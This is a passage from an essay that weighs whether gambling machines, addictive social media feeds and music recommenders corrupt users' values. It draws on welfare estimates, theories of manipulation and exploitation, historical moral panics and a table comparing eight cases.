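In 2010 Australia's Productivity Commission estimated that gambling brought the country benefits of A$12.1 billion to A$15.8 billion a year, counting players' enjoyment and tax revenue. It put the social costs of problem gambling at A$4.7 billion to A$8.4 billion, which leaves a net benefit of A$3.7 billion to A$11.1 billion. The totals include lotteries and racing, so they don't show that gambling machines alone do more good than harm.

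Economists usually estimate enjoyment as consumer surplus, the difference between what people would be willing to pay for something and what they actually pay. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the formula is:

Surplus = spending ÷ (2 × price sensitivity)

Price sensitivity is the percentage by which someone would cut back if the price rose by 1 percent. A casual player who loses $10 a week and has a sensitivity of 1 gets a surplus of $5. A compulsive player who loses $400 a week and would hardly cut back at all, with a sensitivity of 0.25, gets a surplus of $800. Taken literally, the formula implies that the compulsive player benefits far more from gambling than the casual player does.

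The Commission avoided this result by not treating problem gamblers' spending as a measure of how much they benefit. Its estimate therefore depends on who counts as a problem gambler and how much they would spend without the problem. But millions of people enjoy making small bets, and leaving out their enjoyment would be just as misleading.

The benefits of social media look larger still. Even the lowest estimate of what a single platform is worth to Americans is more than twice the estimated cost of overuse. But the estimates of worth rely on how much individuals would need to be paid to leave a platform, and that amount can be high even when they wish nobody had the product, as it was for the students on TikTok.

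If most users benefit, a restriction that protects a minority takes something from everyone else. It also insults competent adults by implying that the government understands their interests better than they do. Bhargava and Velasquez, in *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, acknowledge this insult but argue that addictive platforms insult users more. A paternalist at least considers what is good for people, whereas a platform that uses their own data to make itself harder to resist treats their interests as if they didn't matter.

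That is a serious charge against the platforms, but it doesn't answer the complaint about paternalism, because a company's disrespect for the nurse doesn't entitle a legislature to disrespect her too.

A better reply, from Bhargava and Velasquez, is that platforms could provide most of their benefits without addictive features such as endless feeds. This argument is weaker for personalised ranking, because users with chronological feeds were less likely to keep coming back, and some of them presumably missed something they valued.

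Some restrictions also barely inconvenience untroubled users. Colin Camerer and other economists proposed in 2003 that governments look for rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and barely affect people who don't. They called this "asymmetric paternalism". For example, a pause between episodes delays a contented viewer by a few seconds and gives everyone else a chance to stop. Norway's removal of its slot machines was much harder on people who played happily.

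Telling people to stay away is also less realistic for feeds than for casinos. Bhargava and Velasquez point out that a recovering gambler can avoid casinos, but hardly anyone can avoid the internet, and seeing or using a phone may bring back the craving. A shift worker who reads her rota on the same phone that has her video app can't easily avoid that phone.

### Friends, teachers and thrillers

Schools, friends and art also change what people care about, often without their consent. On a panel published by American Compass, one writer saw little difference between writing and making these products: "I want readers to stay with the thing that I am creating." Novelists also try to hold people's attention, so trying to do that isn't enough to make a product corrupting.

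Critics need a way to separate corrupting influences from ordinary ones. Bypassing reflection is not enough to make an influence corrupting, because many good influences do that too. People usually come to love a song without reasoning their way into it, for example. Colburn similarly points out that people rarely produce hunger or the desire for sleep by conscious effort.

Concealment is more promising. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Elsewhere they compare a group of friends who openly parade martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink with a group who secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where that person will see them. They think only the second group is manipulative,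 even though its influence is healthier, because people can take an influence into account if they know about it.

Virtual reels clearly fail this test because they work by giving players a false impression of the odds. Autoplay passes because the countdown is on the screen. Feed ranking falls somewhere in between. The nurse knows that software chooses her videos, but she may not know that it has learned which ones keep her watching at one in the morning.

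The concealment test therefore misses much of what people complain about. Someone who sees exactly what an app is doing, struggles against it and loses has faced the equivalent of the martinis. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would call this temptation, but it can still be engineered compulsion. The test also applies to the friends with their articles, whom most people would forgive.

Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation is "sometimes hidden, always careless". Roughly, a careless person influences others by whatever means work, without caring whether those means help them see good reasons for what they do. This description fits a feed that maximises predicted clicks fairly well. A company that ranks by what users say was worth their time is at least less careless. But the description also fits an advertising jingle, which few people would call corrupting.

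Bhargava and Velasquez argue that platforms exploit their users. They define exploitation as taking advantage of someone's vulnerability for one's own ends in a way that disrespects them. The definition requires disrespect because a basketball player who takes advantage of a defender's lapse of attention does nothing wrong. They argue that platforms disrespect users by adapting to each one. A feed uses data about each user's behavior to keep that user on it for longer, whereas a cigarette doesn't become more addictive for a particular smoker as she smokes.

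When a product adapts to each user, it matters what the adapting is for. A thriller writer exploits readers' curiosity with cliffhangers, but everyone gets the same ones, and the writer can't add another when one reader gets bored. A good tutor does adapt to each pupil, and may use what she learns to keep a bored child working. But she is trying to teach the child something, and will stop when the child has learned it.

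Bhargava and Velasquez distinguish between companies by how they earn their money. A tobacco company still profits if customers throw their cigarettes away, and a streaming service can profit from subscribers who rarely watch, but a platform that sells advertising needs people to spend time on it. This distinction is an imperfect guide, because Netflix used autoplay, which lengthens sessions, even when its income came almost entirely from subscriptions.

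No single test separates all the cases, but three together do fairly well. A friend who teaches someone to love opera could explain the whole method without weakening it, would stop if asked, and gains nothing from keeping anyone up all night. A slot machine's virtual reel fails the first test, because explaining it would weaken its effect. A feed at one in the morning may pass the first test but fail the third, because its operator gains from keeping the user awake. The more of these tests an influence fails, the less it resembles friendship or art.

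### Panics, and judges who change

Sociologists use the term "moral panic" for public alarm out of proportion to the threat. New York banned pinball machines in 1942, when officials said they took schoolchildren's money and encouraged gambling, and kept the ban until 1976. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and publishers responded by censoring themselves. The historian Carol Tilley later found that Wertham had distorted the evidence. These cases give people who agree with today's critics of social media a reason to ask whether they would also have agreed with Wertham.

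Sceptics can point out that estimates of social media addiction vary widely. Bhargava and Velasquez cite studies that put it at 8.6 percent of a group of young Peruvians, 12 percent of Chinese college students and 36.9 percent of Indian students who used social media. In an American survey, 59 percent of users felt addicted. Researchers used different questionnaires or simply asked people whether they felt addicted. Bhargava and Velasquez also cite experiments and long-term studies to show that addiction causes harm, but several of these measured the effect of using Facebook, not of being addicted to it.

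The best reply to this objection is that many of the critics use these products themselves. Wertham worried about what other people read, but gamblers who exclude themselves from gambling and people who pay to keep limits on their phone use are judging their own habits, even if some of them learned the word "addiction" from the news. The objection is stronger when the concern is about children, because adults are then judging other people's habits.

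The opposite worry is that people will stop objecting because the products have changed them. In 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa warned that recorded music would discourage people from learning to play and sing. Few families now gather round a piano, and hardly anyone seems to mind. Sousa may have been wrong about what mattered, or we may have stopped missing something worth having. Similarly, if everyone eventually takes pictures mainly for likes, perhaps nobody will notice what the photographer gave up.

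There is little sign so far that familiarity with these products makes people more accepting of them. Young American men are prime customers for betting apps, and the share of them who think legal sports betting is bad for society more than doubled in three years. That is a single trend over a short time, and acceptance may still grow. Asking people who have never used a product is an imperfect safeguard against this effect, since they may not know what the product offers.

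### Eight cases

The table applies the four opening questions to eight cases. The last column shows whether people with different ethical theories would probably agree that the product has corrupted the user's values, or that it hasn't.

| Case | Does the user disown it? | Would the user reject the process? | Does the design profit from a gap? | Overridden or changed? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
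| A gambler who excluded himself and then found a site that let him bet | Yes | Very probably | Yes | Overridden | Holds: corruption |
| A player who thinks she is winning because of disguised losses | Not yet | Yes, after seeing the figures | Yes | Neither yet; she has a false belief | Holds that it is deception; weakens on corruption |
| A fourteen-year-old who scrolls past midnight on school nights | Sometimes | Hard to say at that age | Yes | Mostly overridden | Holds that the child needs protection; weakens on corruption |
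| The nurse with her videos | After midnight | Some of it | Yes | Overridden | Weakens |
| The widower who plays for relief | No | Probably not | Only if he would choose less on reflection | Perhaps changed | Weakens |
| A reader who worries more about crime after switching to an algorithmic feed | No | Possibly | Not obviously | Beliefs or priorities changed | Fails |
| The photographer who lives for likes | No | Unclear | Perhaps | Changed | Fails |
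| A listener whose music recommender widened her taste | No | No | Little or none | Changed | Holds: no corruption |

People with different ethical theories can agree about the self-excluded gambler as readily as about the retired teacher on Parkinson's tablets. Becker and Murphy could say that the gambler changed his mind, but he chose the ban so that a later change of mind wouldn't count.

People begin to disagree when they judge the nurse's case. A hedonist has to weigh her laughter against her tiredness, and might conclude that on some nights the laughter outweighed it. A Kantian will care more that she meant to stop at ten past eleven. Many people would agree that the app took advantage of her but find "corruption" too strong a word for losing an hour or two of sleep.

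Hedonists and Aristotelians disagree completely about the photographer. A hedonist sees a cheerful woman with a hobby, while an Aristotelian may think she has exchanged a worthwhile skill for applause. Further facts about the app might not settle the dispute, because they disagree about what makes a life go well. The case of the reader worried about crime has the added difficulty that people are likely to judge the change by whether they share the reader's new politics.

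The listener's taste has changed at least as much as the photographer's, but few people would object to the change. Suppose she was tired of playing the same three albums and asked the service for something different. Colburn would call this character planning, which means deliberately shaping one's own preferences. She knows what the recommender did, could tell a friend about it without embarrassment, and still enjoys the old albums.

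She may not be typical, however. Ashton Anderson and others reported in 2020 that Spotify users listened to a narrower range of music when they relied on its recommendations, and that users who broadened their listening did so mainly by choosing more of the music themselves. The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that the recommendations narrowed anyone's taste.

Her case would also look different if the service had concealed its reasons. Spotify's Discovery Mode lets artists and labels accept a lower royalty on a song in return for a better chance that the software will recommend it. A listener who learned that she had heard a favourite song partly because it was cheaper to play might feel cheated, or she might not mind, since she likes the song either way.
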